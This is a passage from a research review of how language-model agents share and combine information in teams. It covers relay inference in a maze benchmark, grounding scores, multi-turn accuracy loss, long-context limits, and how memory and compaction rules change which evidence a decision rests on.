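Davidson and colleagues used the effect of the opening in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes its place. In the shortest version, o3 writes one message, GPT-4.1-mini replies, and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini continues in o3's place. That one message substantially improved GPT-4.1-mini's results, and the same method worked for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have given away the complete route.

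The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two weak models and later replacing one with o3. The longer the weak models had already talked, the less this helped, probably because o3 continued in the conversation's existing style.

They attribute the success of relay inference to grounding, since o3's opening defines the coordinates. But o3's opening typically also lists every cell it can see, which gives its partner the missing half of the maze. The improvement could come from the list of cells, the defined coordinates or both. Researchers could test this by comparing an opening that only defines the coordinates with one that lists the cells without defining the coordinates.

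### Does better grounding predict success?

Davidson and colleagues also looked for a statistical link between grounding and success in about 2,600 conversations, covering 53 pairings of 13 models. Language models checked whether each agent did three things: align on the start and goal, share its map, and try to merge the two maps. Each agent could earn three points, and the pair could earn two more for merging the maps at the outset or one for doing so gradually:

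grounding score = (points for both agents + points for timing) ÷ 8

Pairings with higher grounding scores did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between the score and the average weighted outcome. After adjustment for model strength, model family and other factors, a perfect grounding score was associated with an estimated weighted outcome 0.30 higher than a score of zero. About 38% of this difference was associated with planning more than three moves ahead. Such planning had no measurable benefit in pairs with a grounding score of zero, but a benefit of about 0.24 in pairs with a perfect score. This makes sense because an agent can't plan a reliable route through cells it has no information about.

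However, only two of the score's eight points are for mutual understanding, namely agreeing on the start and the goal. Two are for sharing maps, which is disclosure, and four are for merging them, which is closer to integration. The two Grok-3 agents could have earned the points for the start and goal while using different coordinates. The analysis therefore shows that pairs do better when they share and combine their maps, but not how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding.

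The researchers acknowledge that the link may also not be causal. A more capable model may write better openings and make fewer mistakes later, and they adjusted for model strength using only three levels. When they repeated the analysis with a different model as the annotator, they found the same pattern, but weaker.

### Misread maps and agreement on every move

Some failures begin when an agent misreads its own map. In one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected a move because it mistook an open cell for a wall. Grok-3-mini pointed out that the cell was open on the map Gemini had shared earlier, and Gemini corrected itself. A single agent can make the same mistake, but in a pair the partner may accept the wrong report as fact. The partner can correct the report only if it has other evidence, which is another reason to share whole maps early.

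The rule that agents must agree on every move may also account for part of the gap. A pair that handles each move correctly 95% of the time would complete an eight-move route only 66% of the time. A single agent also needs eight correct moves, but it writes the whole route at once and can then review it. Pairs have many more chances to lose track of their position. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck asking for agreement on a move it had already made. In other runs, its two copies split up to explore separately, which the grading program counted as a failure.

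GPT-5's near-perfect score shows that a capable model can handle the rule, but not how much the rule lowers weaker models' scores. The benchmark has no condition in which one agent with both half maps moves one step at a time, or in which two agents agree on a complete route. Either would help show how much of the loss in performance comes from moving step by step and how much from communicating. The instructions also tell agents that the game is timed and that they should hurry, which may discourage long, careful openings.

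Davidson and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The conversations fit easily into the context window, since they usually ended after 20 to 40 messages and the median message was under 100 tokens. Failed pairs also rarely ran out of turns.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 32 tasks and 11 models. All 11 models lost the largest share of their single-agent performance on spatial tasks, where agents can easily use different coordinates. But one wrong step can also ruin the rest of a route, so this pattern does not prove that misunderstanding is the main cause.

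They then added four instructions to the prompt, which together recovered 38% of the loss. They removed each instruction in turn to see which ones mattered.

| Instruction removed | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Combine both agents' facts before deciding | 36% |
| Make only claims that one agent's data support | 28% |
| Ask the partner for missing facts | 18% |
| Recompute the partner's answer before accepting it | 10% |

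The margins of error are 13 to 15 points, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, an explicit instruction to combine the facts seems to have added little once the other three instructions were in place, even though failing to combine them best predicted a large loss in the original conversations. A behaviour can accompany success without causing it, which is also a reason for caution about the grounding score in the maze study.

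Sun and colleagues call a claim "grounded" if it can be traced to what either agent stated, so their second instruction would not necessarily stop agents from mixing up rows and columns. *PARLEY* (2026), a later benchmark of two-agent puzzles, comes closer to measuring misunderstanding. It attributes 17.4% of failures to messages that did not establish a shared understanding. Recomputing the partner's answer can help catch several kinds of error, including misunderstandings. If the first Grok-3 agent had checked the move down against its own map, it would have found that the cell was hidden, so it had no evidence of a path there.

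## Can one model combine facts that are all in its own context?

A single model can usually combine a few facts that it reads together, especially if it writes out its reasoning first. It does worse when the answer depends on many facts, and often much worse when the facts arrive over several messages. The number of facts can't by itself explain why teams score lower than a single agent with all the data, because it affects both. Separate messages might explain it, because the single agent in the full-information baseline gets everything at once, while a team member receives its teammates' facts a few at a time.

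### Finding a fact and deriving another

Suppose a model reads that Ada was born in 1950, Ben in 1962 and Cleo in 1971, and that Dan was born in the same year as Ben. If someone asks when Ben was born, the model has to find only one fact, but if they ask about Dan, it has to find that he was born in the same year as Ben and then look up Ben's birth year.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind that is only seven sentences long. Three sentences give birth years, three each state that two people were born in the same year, and the last is the question. The models had to name the year immediately, without writing the intermediate step. None reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. These were research models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well do better.

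Press and colleagues described a related weakness in 2023 and called it the compositionality gap. Models could recall two facts from their training and still fail a question that depended on both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later research on models' internals found that models often retrieved the intermediate fact but did not use it in their higher layers, the last stages of processing before the output. A model has a fixed number of layers, so when it retrieves a fact late, few layers remain to use it. If the model writes the fact down, it can read it back and start the next step from the first layer.

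The gap matters less for most current models because they can reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written that Dan's year is the same as Ben's, only a simple lookup remains. Agents in team experiments also receive their facts as text, so they don't have to recall them from training. The gap may still affect agents that must reply in a sentence or two without reasoning first.

### Many facts and long texts

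Current models are very good at finding one fact in a long text. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on single-fact questions at every length up to a million characters. An answer counted only if the model also identified the right evidence. Even models that did very well on these questions lost more accuracy when they had to combine several pieces of evidence.

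The same difference appears in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) with collections of documents, and in *ContextFact* (2026) with long chat histories.

| Source and length of text | Finding facts in one place | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B, 28,000 tokens | 100% | 90% (finding the most common words) |
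| *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Qwen3-235B, 128,000 tokens | 92% | 76% (counting or comparing across documents) |
| *ContextFact*, about 104,000 tokens | 94% and 98% (facts from the user and from the assistant) | 75% (questions about several chats) |

Some of the extra errors may still be failures to find a fact. If a model finds each fact 98% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all of 20 facts only 67% of the time. The rest of the time it will fail however well it reasons. But missed facts can't explain every result. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B got only about 30% right when it had to follow a value through six steps, such as "x is 7, y equals x". It found single facts perfectly at that length, although they were always in the same position, which made them easier to find.

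*Oolong* (2025) is a benchmark of questions that depend on many entries in a text. Accuracy fell steadily as the texts grew:

| Length in tokens | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 91% | 86% |
| 16,000 | 88% | 84% |
| 32,000 | 82% | 76% |
| 64,000 | 71% | 61% |
| 128,000 | 62% | 46% |

A longer text of this kind contains more entries, so the model has more to combine as well as more to read. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) helps separate the two. GPT-5 handled long texts well when it needed one fact, did worse when it needed nearly every entry, and began to fail at even shorter lengths when it had to consider nearly every pair of entries. A hundred entries form 4,950 pairs, so the work grows much faster than the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports similar evidence for newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini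 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several models did well on synthetic texts of 128,000 tokens, but scores fell steeply on harder tasks.

The decline isn't always steep. In *WildTrace* (2026), where models had to piece together evidence from whole documents, the leading systems lost accuracy gradually as the documents grew, and some improved again at certain lengths.

Irrelevant text can also make a model worse at combining facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by inserting unrelated essays between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding up variables fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its ability to retrieve the facts fell by only 8%. The number of facts stayed the same, so the added text must have interfered with using them. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the size of the effect may be very different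 in current models.

Models also use facts at the beginning and end of a text more reliably than those in between, an effect that Nelson Liu and colleagues described as "lost in the middle" in a 2024 paper. Models have since become far better at finding single facts, but in *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still made the least use of evidence near the middle of texts only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

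Text length alone is unlikely to make a single agent fail on Silo-Bench. At 32,000 tokens, slightly more than a 100-agent task contains, Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 92.6% of the questions in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* that required combining documents, and its accuracy fell to 59.6% at 200,000 tokens. Teams of the same model did worst on Silo-Bench. The Silo-Bench tasks are harder in another way, since many of them require an exact calculation over every number.

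### One message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a model receives the facts. They split each instruction from existing benchmark tasks into pieces. For example, one maths problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 per hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. They divided it into five pieces: the question, the snowball fight he is preparing for, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

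The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs for each instruction. Each model got the task in three ways: as the original instruction, as a list of all its pieces in one message, and as a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The table shows averages calculated from the published scores of all 15 models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

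| Task | Original instruction | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| Writing database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Calling other software | 90% | 89% | 51% |
| Maths word problems | 87% | 86% | 60% |

Across all six tasks, models kept about 95% of their original performance when the pieces came in one message and 61% when they came over several turns. The paper's introduction reports a smaller drop, from an average of 90% with the original instruction to 65% in the conversations, which does not match the results table.

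The joined message is a control that contains the same pieces as the conversation, so the rewording can explain only a small part of the loss. Most of the conversations also fit into 8,000 tokens, which rules out very long texts as the cause. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after every piece and only its best attempt counted.

Models lost accuracy on some tasks but not on translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they had the whole text. They could translate each pair of sentences separately, whereas in the snowball problem a new fact can change the whole answer.

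The models could often combine the pieces, but not reliably. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores across conversations about the same problem. When the pieces came separately, the 90th-percentile score fell by only about 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. If the models had been consistently unable to combine facts, the 90th-percentile score would have fallen much more.

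### Newer models still lose accuracy

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

Other teams have found both larger and smaller losses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5% on the four tasks in the table above when the pieces were revealed in a logical order, although the model's four published scores for the original instructions average 91.1%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all six tasks and reports drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. These drops are smaller in points partly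 because the two additional tasks have low scores to begin with.

Neither team included the joined message, so some of these losses could come from the rewording. *SCB* (2026), a test of models that converse in speech, did. Four commercial systems scored 5.0 to 25.3 points lower when the pieces came separately. A fifth scored 77.5% in all three conditions, so separating the pieces does not always lower the score.

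### Early answers that later text builds on

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too soon, guess at what is missing and then rely on their own guesses. After the first four pieces of the snowball problem, a model might calculate 60 ÷ 20 and answer 3 hours. When it is then told about the melting, it should start again with a net gain of 12 snowballs an hour and answer 5 hours. But its earlier solution is now part of the text it reads, and it may rely on that solution instead of starting again.

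In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9% when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. This does not prove that early answers cause failure, since some problems may both invite early answers and be harder to solve.

In a more convincing experiment, the simulated user told GPT-4o at the end of a conversation that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated all the pieces in one list and asked it to try again.

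| What GPT-4o received | Average score on four tasks |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then a list of all the pieces | 76.6% |

The final list recovered a little over half of the loss. GPT-4o then had every fact in the latest message, so the remaining 14-point loss was probably caused by what was already in the conversation, including its own wrong answers.

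In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the model's earlier replies from split maths problems, and accuracy partly recovered. In real conversations, another model judged that GPT-5.2 carried over a mistake or a wrong assumption from an earlier reply in 14% of its turns. The researchers retested 96 of these cases, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the problem rather than their length, though some of the mistakes might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had simply tried again.

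Deleting a model's earlier replies does not always help, because some of them are useful. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations with the word "Acknowledged", the average score rose only from 55.0% to 57.7%. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. It helped on tasks that involved calling other software but hurt on coding tasks, where a model may need its earlier draft.

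The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in a selection of failed conversations. In 48.4% of the conversations about tasks with right or wrong answers, changing a single reply produced a correct final answer. That figure overstates the harm from individual replies, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a rerun can succeed by luck. In a check with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply gained about 8 points over a rerun with the original reply.

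#### Did the models misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue instead that a model misreads what the user wants, for example by taking new information as approval of its last answer. They had a model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. A tool that stored and retrieved the user's facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem.

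The success of the rewritten request is not evidence for their explanation over Laban's, because rewriting the request clarifies what the user wants but also puts all the facts in one message and removes the model's earlier answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues further argue that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, because essential information is missing from the conversation. But in this benchmark the information is all there by the end, since models do nearly as well with the joined pieces as with the original instruction. Training can also help. Luo, Liu and colleagues (*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, 2026) trained models on split maths problems to keep compact running notes. These models handled new split problems better, even when they could see the full conversation and didn't depend on their notes.

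### Does more reasoning help?

Written reasoning helps models combine facts, but it doesn't reliably stop them from answering too early. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, turning on written reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The gains were smallest in tests of whether a model could avoid acting too soon.

The two reasoning models in Laban's experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their performance when the pieces came separately, about as much as the other models. The reasoning models' replies were also a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more unfounded assumptions. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, still fell from 94.7% to 60.8% in the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues.

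Letting a model reason at greater length can remove some errors, as it did when Chu and Shen's model had to read a table of 1,024 entries. But a model can also fill the available tokens with repetition. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-32B had to count records in long texts. When a text of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, the model was right in 22 of 30 cases without written reasoning and in only 14 with it. Twelve of the reasoned answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and in nine of those the model was repeating itself, so a higher limit might not have helped. When the researchers configured the model for long inputs, reasoning improved its average accuracy at every length they tested.

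Longer tasks also give models more chances to make mistakes. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), models worked through command-line tasks in several segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Claude passed all six segments in 47% of runs and GLM in 16%, so the gap between them grew from 14 points to 31. Errors compound in the same way for a team that needs many correct messages in a row, even if each agent reasons as well as it would alone.

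### How much of a team's failure can this explain?

Ordinary reasoning limits explain much of why scores fall as problems grow, since Silo-Bench's single agent also did much worse with more data. But when a team scores below a single agent given the same facts, the difference must come from something absent from the single-agent setup.

The baseline doesn't account for the effect of receiving facts in stages. Models in Laban's experiment lost 39% of their performance even though they worked alone and eventually received every fact. People in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem when they had to state a preference after the first of three partial lists. A team can therefore do worse than the baseline partly because of a weakness that each member would also have alone.

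To measure that part, researchers would need a second baseline, in which one agent receives the facts from a script in the same order and at the same pace as a team member. Silo-Bench, HiddenBench and the maze benchmark all lack this baseline. The 39% from Laban's experiment cannot substitute for it, because the tasks differ and Laban's models did not know that more facts were coming. Silo-Bench agents know that they lack information, though this may make little difference. In Laban's experiment, telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once raised its average score by only about one point.

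HiddenBench is a closer match because its agents argue for an option before they have heard all the facts. The gain from Laban's final list of pieces also makes it more plausible that the secretary in HiddenBench helped by gathering scattered facts, not only by prompting agents to disclose more.

In the maze task, receiving the facts over many turns may explain some of the performance loss in o3's pairs, along with misunderstandings and the need to agree on every move. But pairs of GPT-5 agents solved nearly every maze under the same conditions, so a capable model can keep combining facts throughout a conversation, at least on a small grid.

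Single-model limits also can't explain failures in which a necessary fact never reached the agent, such as the errors in Chu and Shen's lookup conversations when the question was missing. These limits are a plausible cause of a substantial part of the loss only when the messages show that the agent received everything it needed.

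## How does memory change the evidence a decision rests on?

A memory that contains only true facts can still change a team's decision, because leaving some facts out can change which option the rest favor. In an experiment by Imel and colleagues, agents stated every fact they had, and software then selected some of them to show a final decision maker. When Llama-3.1-8B made the decision, it chose correctly 11% of the time with one selection method and 90% of the time with another on the same tasks. Models also often chose wrongly when they were shown every fact, because they gave more weight to facts that several agents had stated.

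Agents need memories because a long history may not fit in the context window, and models can become less accurate well before the window is full. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the usual method, called compaction. When the history reaches a set fraction of the window, the software replaces it with a shorter version. The model no longer receives whatever the shorter version omits (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

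A memory therefore has to be sufficient in the same sense as a message. According to *KVMem* (2026), no summary that drops details can guarantee this unless its writer knows which questions will come later. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model keep only the sentences it judged necessary for a current question. At a quarter of the original length, this raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over random deletion. On later questions, no method of choosing sentences for the current question did detectably better than random deletion.

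Researchers disagree about how much compaction hurts. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on tasks it could reliably solve with its full history. After compaction, the agent solved 46.0% to 68.5% of them, depending on which model wrote the summary. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with million-token windows did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent that works with files may be able to look up a lost detail again, but someone who has only the notes of a finished discussion can't.

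### Choosing a scanner supplier

Imel and colleagues built a benchmark called CrossProfile from 60 sets of 12 facts. In one set, a hospital has to choose a scanner supplier from Ostrava, Hallum and Brightline, weighing price, electrical safety and repair response equally.

| Role | Fact |
|---|---|
| Supporting | Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit. |
| Supporting | Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours. |
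| Supporting | Ostrava's price is about 8% below the other bids. |
| Supporting | Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair calls last year. |
| Supporting | Hallum raised its invoices by 11% after the first year. |
| Decoy | Hallum has passed every electrical safety inspection. |
| Decoy | Hallum reached 90% of repair calls within two hours last year. |
| Decoy | Ostrava once failed a leakage test on a batch of scanners. |
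| Irrelevant | Four other facts, such as a magazine's criticism of Ostrava's logo |

A decoy is a true and relevant fact that favours a wrong option. The researchers find the right answer by adding one point for each fact in a supplier's favour and subtracting one for each fact against it. Ostrava scores 3 − 1 = 2, Hallum scores 2 − 2 = 0, and Brightline scores 0, so Ostrava is the right choice.

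Each supporting fact either raises Ostrava's score or lowers Hallum's, and each decoy does the opposite. The score difference in any memory is therefore easy to calculate:

Ostrava's lead over Hallum = supporting facts kept − decoys kept

With all the facts, Ostrava leads Hallum by 5 − 3 = 2. If a memory holds only the three decoys and Ostrava's low price, the lead becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so Hallum looks better even though every fact in the memory is true. Ostrava can also lose its lead by accident. If a memory holds seven of the twelve facts, chosen at random, Ostrava ties with or trails Hallum 32% of the time.

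The researchers made eight versions of each set, 480 tasks in total, and kept the wording of the facts the same in all eight. The versions differ in who receives the supporting facts, the decoys and the irrelevant facts. Each of these three kinds is either shared with all four agents or divided so that each fact goes to only one agent. In the classic hidden profile, the supporting facts are divided and the decoys are shared, so all four agents know that Hallum is safe and usually quick, but only one knows that Ostrava is cheaper.

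A script makes the agents state everything they know, so disclosure can't fail. A memory rule then determines what to keep, and a new copy of the model decides from the task description, the options and the memory. In the main tests, the memory could hold 60% of the tokens needed to store all the facts.

### Rare facts and relevant facts

These are the average results over all 480 tasks for the two small open models in the study:

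| What the memory keeps | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random facts | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| The facts that the fewest agents stated | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| The facts that came up first | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Facts the model judges relevant to the criteria, rarest first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| A written summary of the evidence | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| All facts, with no limit on length | 73.1% | 72.6% |
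| Nothing | 42.2% | 30.6% |

Keeping the rarest facts seems a sensible way to protect private information, but on average it did no better than choosing at random. The average hides large differences between the versions. These are Qwen's results when the irrelevant facts were private:

| Supporting facts | Decoys | Rarest first | Earliest first | Relevant first | Random | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
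| Private | Shared | 96.7% | 26.1% | 74.4% | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| Shared | Private | 22.2% | 96.1% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Shared | Shared | 58.3% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Private | Private | 68.9% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

In the classic hidden profile (first row), the rarest-first rule reached 90% to 97% across both models and both ways of assigning the irrelevant facts. When the supporting facts were shared and the decoys private, the rule fell to between 18% and 40%. Over all of Qwen's tasks, it did about 20 points better than random selection when the decoys were shared and about 21 points worse when they were private, so the two effects cancelled out. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed the same reversal.

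HiddenBench alone would overstate the rule's value, because its shared facts favour a wrong option by design. Any rule that discards shared facts will do well on such tasks, whether or not rare facts are generally more useful. With scripted disclosure, the rule brought Qwen to 88.2%, compared with 51.3% for a written summary. A memory with only the shared facts scored 5.6%, far below an empty one.

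Keeping the relevant facts worked better on average, but in the classic case it scored below rarest-first, by 20 points with Llama, 22 with Qwen and 32 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It did worse there because decoys are relevant too. Hallum's inspection record concerns safety, one of the three criteria, so a relevance filter should keep it. Mistakes in judging relevance can't explain the loss, since DeepSeek found 99% of the relevant facts, and a perfect filter based on the researchers' labels still lost 23 to 31 points. Keeping only the supporting facts would require knowing the answer already.

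These losses are measured against a rule that happens to remove every decoy in this case. Relevance-first selection still did much better in this case than the complete list of facts, 74% to 54% on Qwen.

#### Accuracy follows the balance of evidence

The lead of the right option explains most of these differences. When Imel and colleagues combined the results of the four rules that copy facts, accuracy rose steadily with the lead in the memory:

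| Lead of the right option | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| +2 | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| +4 or more | 96.2% | 96.1% |

In the classic case, the rarest-first rule gave Qwen an average of 5.0 supporting facts and almost no decoys, a lead of 5. The relevance rule gave it 4.4 supporting facts and 1.9 decoys, a lead of 2.5. Qwen's accuracy was 97% under the first rule and 74% under the second, roughly what those leads would predict. Once the researchers accounted for the lead and the tone of the irrelevant facts, the choice of rule made no detectable difference.

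The models mostly followed the evidence they received, and many wrong answers came from what the memory left out. This is hard to fix with a simple rule, because to preserve the balance of evidence, the software would have to weigh all the facts against one another before discarding any, which is most of the work of making the decision.

Asking a model to write the memory did not reliably solve the problem. Summaries can help by gathering scattered facts, as the secretary's may have in HiddenBench, but Llama did worse with its own summaries than with random facts. Qwen's summaries led to the right answer 83% of the time when the supporting facts were shared and 61% when they were private. Because each agent stated everything it knew, a shared fact appeared four times in the discussion and a private one once. This repetition may have affected which facts the summary included, how the decision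 maker weighed them, or both.

### Facts that several agents stated

Each copied fact in the memory has a tag listing the agents who stated it. The tags should make no difference when the memory contains all 12 facts, because the right option always leads by two. Yet Qwen was 21 points more accurate, and Llama 14 points, when the supporting facts were shared than when they were private.

The researchers then changed only the tags. These are the results for the classic case with all the facts in the memory:

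| Tags | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54% | 56% | 73% |
| Removed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Reassigned at random | 67% | 68% | not tested |

The facts stayed in the same order in every row, so order can't explain the gains of 13 to 24 points. The models gave the decoys extra weight because the tags showed that all four agents had stated them. The random reassignment shows that the presence of tags alone doesn't cause this effect.

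This is a clear integration failure, since the decision maker had every fact in one short list and still chose the wrong option. The prompt never explains the point system, which might account for some wrong answers, but DeepSeek scored 97% without tags, so the task was clear enough for that model. A full-information baseline also depends on how the researcher presents the facts, since the same model can get mediocre or nearly perfect results with the same 12 facts.

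Even without the tags, both models were still about 7 points more accurate when the supporting facts were shared, perhaps because shared facts tend to appear earlier in the list.

#### When repetition is evidence

Giving more weight to a widely stated fact is sometimes reasonable. If four engineers inspect a scanner separately and all find it safe, their agreement is stronger evidence than one report. In CrossProfile, four agents state the same fact only because the software gave it to all of them, but the decision maker's prompt does not include this information. The extra weight helped when the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were private. In that setup, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

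Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how models respond when told to ignore repetition. Two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Three matching reports from one source provide three times as much evidence as one if their errors are independent, but no more than one if they are copies.

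The researchers told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities went from almost exactly right to typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but it improved them when the reports were copies. A memory would therefore be more useful if it recorded how each agent learned a fact, since a count of agents doesn't show whether their statements are independent.

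### When agents choose what to say

Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. The table shows how often a decision maker then chose correctly from different kinds of notes:

| Notes | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript of the discussion | 22.1% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Nothing | 33.8% | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| All the facts | 70.3% | 61.5% | 89.7% |

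Decision makers did worse with the transcript than with no notes, although the difference for Llama could be due to chance. In these discussions, agents seldom stated a private fact in full, at least according to a text search that misses paraphrases. A decision maker with no notes can only guess, but a transcript that mostly repeats the shared facts is misleading. No memory rule did detectably better than another, because none can keep a fact that no agent mentioned.

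The low scores with the transcript are separate evidence that the agents mentioned few decisive facts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a decision maker could also score low by overlooking a fact that only one agent mentioned.

Telling agents to state their concrete observations before recommending an option raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript from 30.8% to 55.9%, close to its score with all the facts. Qwen gained only 5.6 points, which could be chance. Asking only for a full, careful reply had no clear effect on either model, which suggests that HiddenBench's request for one or two sentences is not the main obstacle. But that request was still in the prompt, so the agents had conflicting instructions.

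The choice of memory began to matter once agents disclosed more. When the researchers also told agents to hold back their recommendations at first, Llama scored 57.1% with a memory of the rarest facts and 22.9% with a memory of the facts that came up first. In the original discussions, it had scored about 29% with either memory.

### When new facts displace an agent's own

An agent's latest answer is also a kind of memory, because the agent and its teammates read it before they continue. In *Collective Emergent Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents that read one another's answers picked up facts they were missing but often wrote less about the facts they already had.

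Three agents each received one of three pieces of evidence needed to answer a question, wrote an answer and revised it twice. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they also read their teammates' latest answers. Another language model estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each agent's reasoning covered each necessary fact. The table shows average results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-35B on two question sets, MuSiQue and 2Wiki. The answer score gives partial credit for words that match the correct answer.

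| Measure | MuSiQue, alone | MuSiQue, with teammates | 2Wiki, alone | 2Wiki, with teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in coverage of own fact | −0.03 | −0.07 | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Change in coverage of teammates' facts | −0.04 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Final answer score | 34.4% | 37.1% | 14.8% | 27.5% |

Communication helped overall, since answer scores rose. It is harder to interpret the cases where an agent's revised answer left out its own fact. According to the paper, each agent could still read its own evidence while revising. The agents also had to write exactly three reasoning steps and a conclusion, which leaves little room for both old and new facts. Leaving out a fact can still do harm, because teammates who see only the revised answer may never learn it.

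Wang and colleagues then replaced the full answers with short fact cards. Each agent wrote one fact from its evidence at the start, and the software showed the cards to all agents in both revisions. On MuSiQue, the answer score rose from 37.1% to 54.5%. The agents kept nearly all their coverage of their own facts and received about a quarter as much text from teammates. On 2Wiki, the score rose only from 27.5% to 32.7%, and the agents wrote even less about their own facts than before.

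Protecting an agent's own facts can also make its answers worse. In a version where agents received only selected cards, the researchers showed them their original evidence again and told them to preserve it. The answer score rose from 36.0% to 43.5% on MuSiQue but fell from 31.1% to 13.7% on 2Wiki, where the agents kept their own facts but took in far fewer from their teammates.

The 2Wiki scores depend heavily on the setup. Another experiment in the same paper used a different response format, and the same two models averaged about 92% after communicating. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves.

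### Memory of long group conversations

Software that stores months of group chat has to find the right messages before a model can weigh them. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120,000 synthetic workplace messages. Its questions include ones about decisions that somebody later reversed and words that mean different things to different people. A "token" is a piece of text to a language-model engineer but a login credential to a security engineer.

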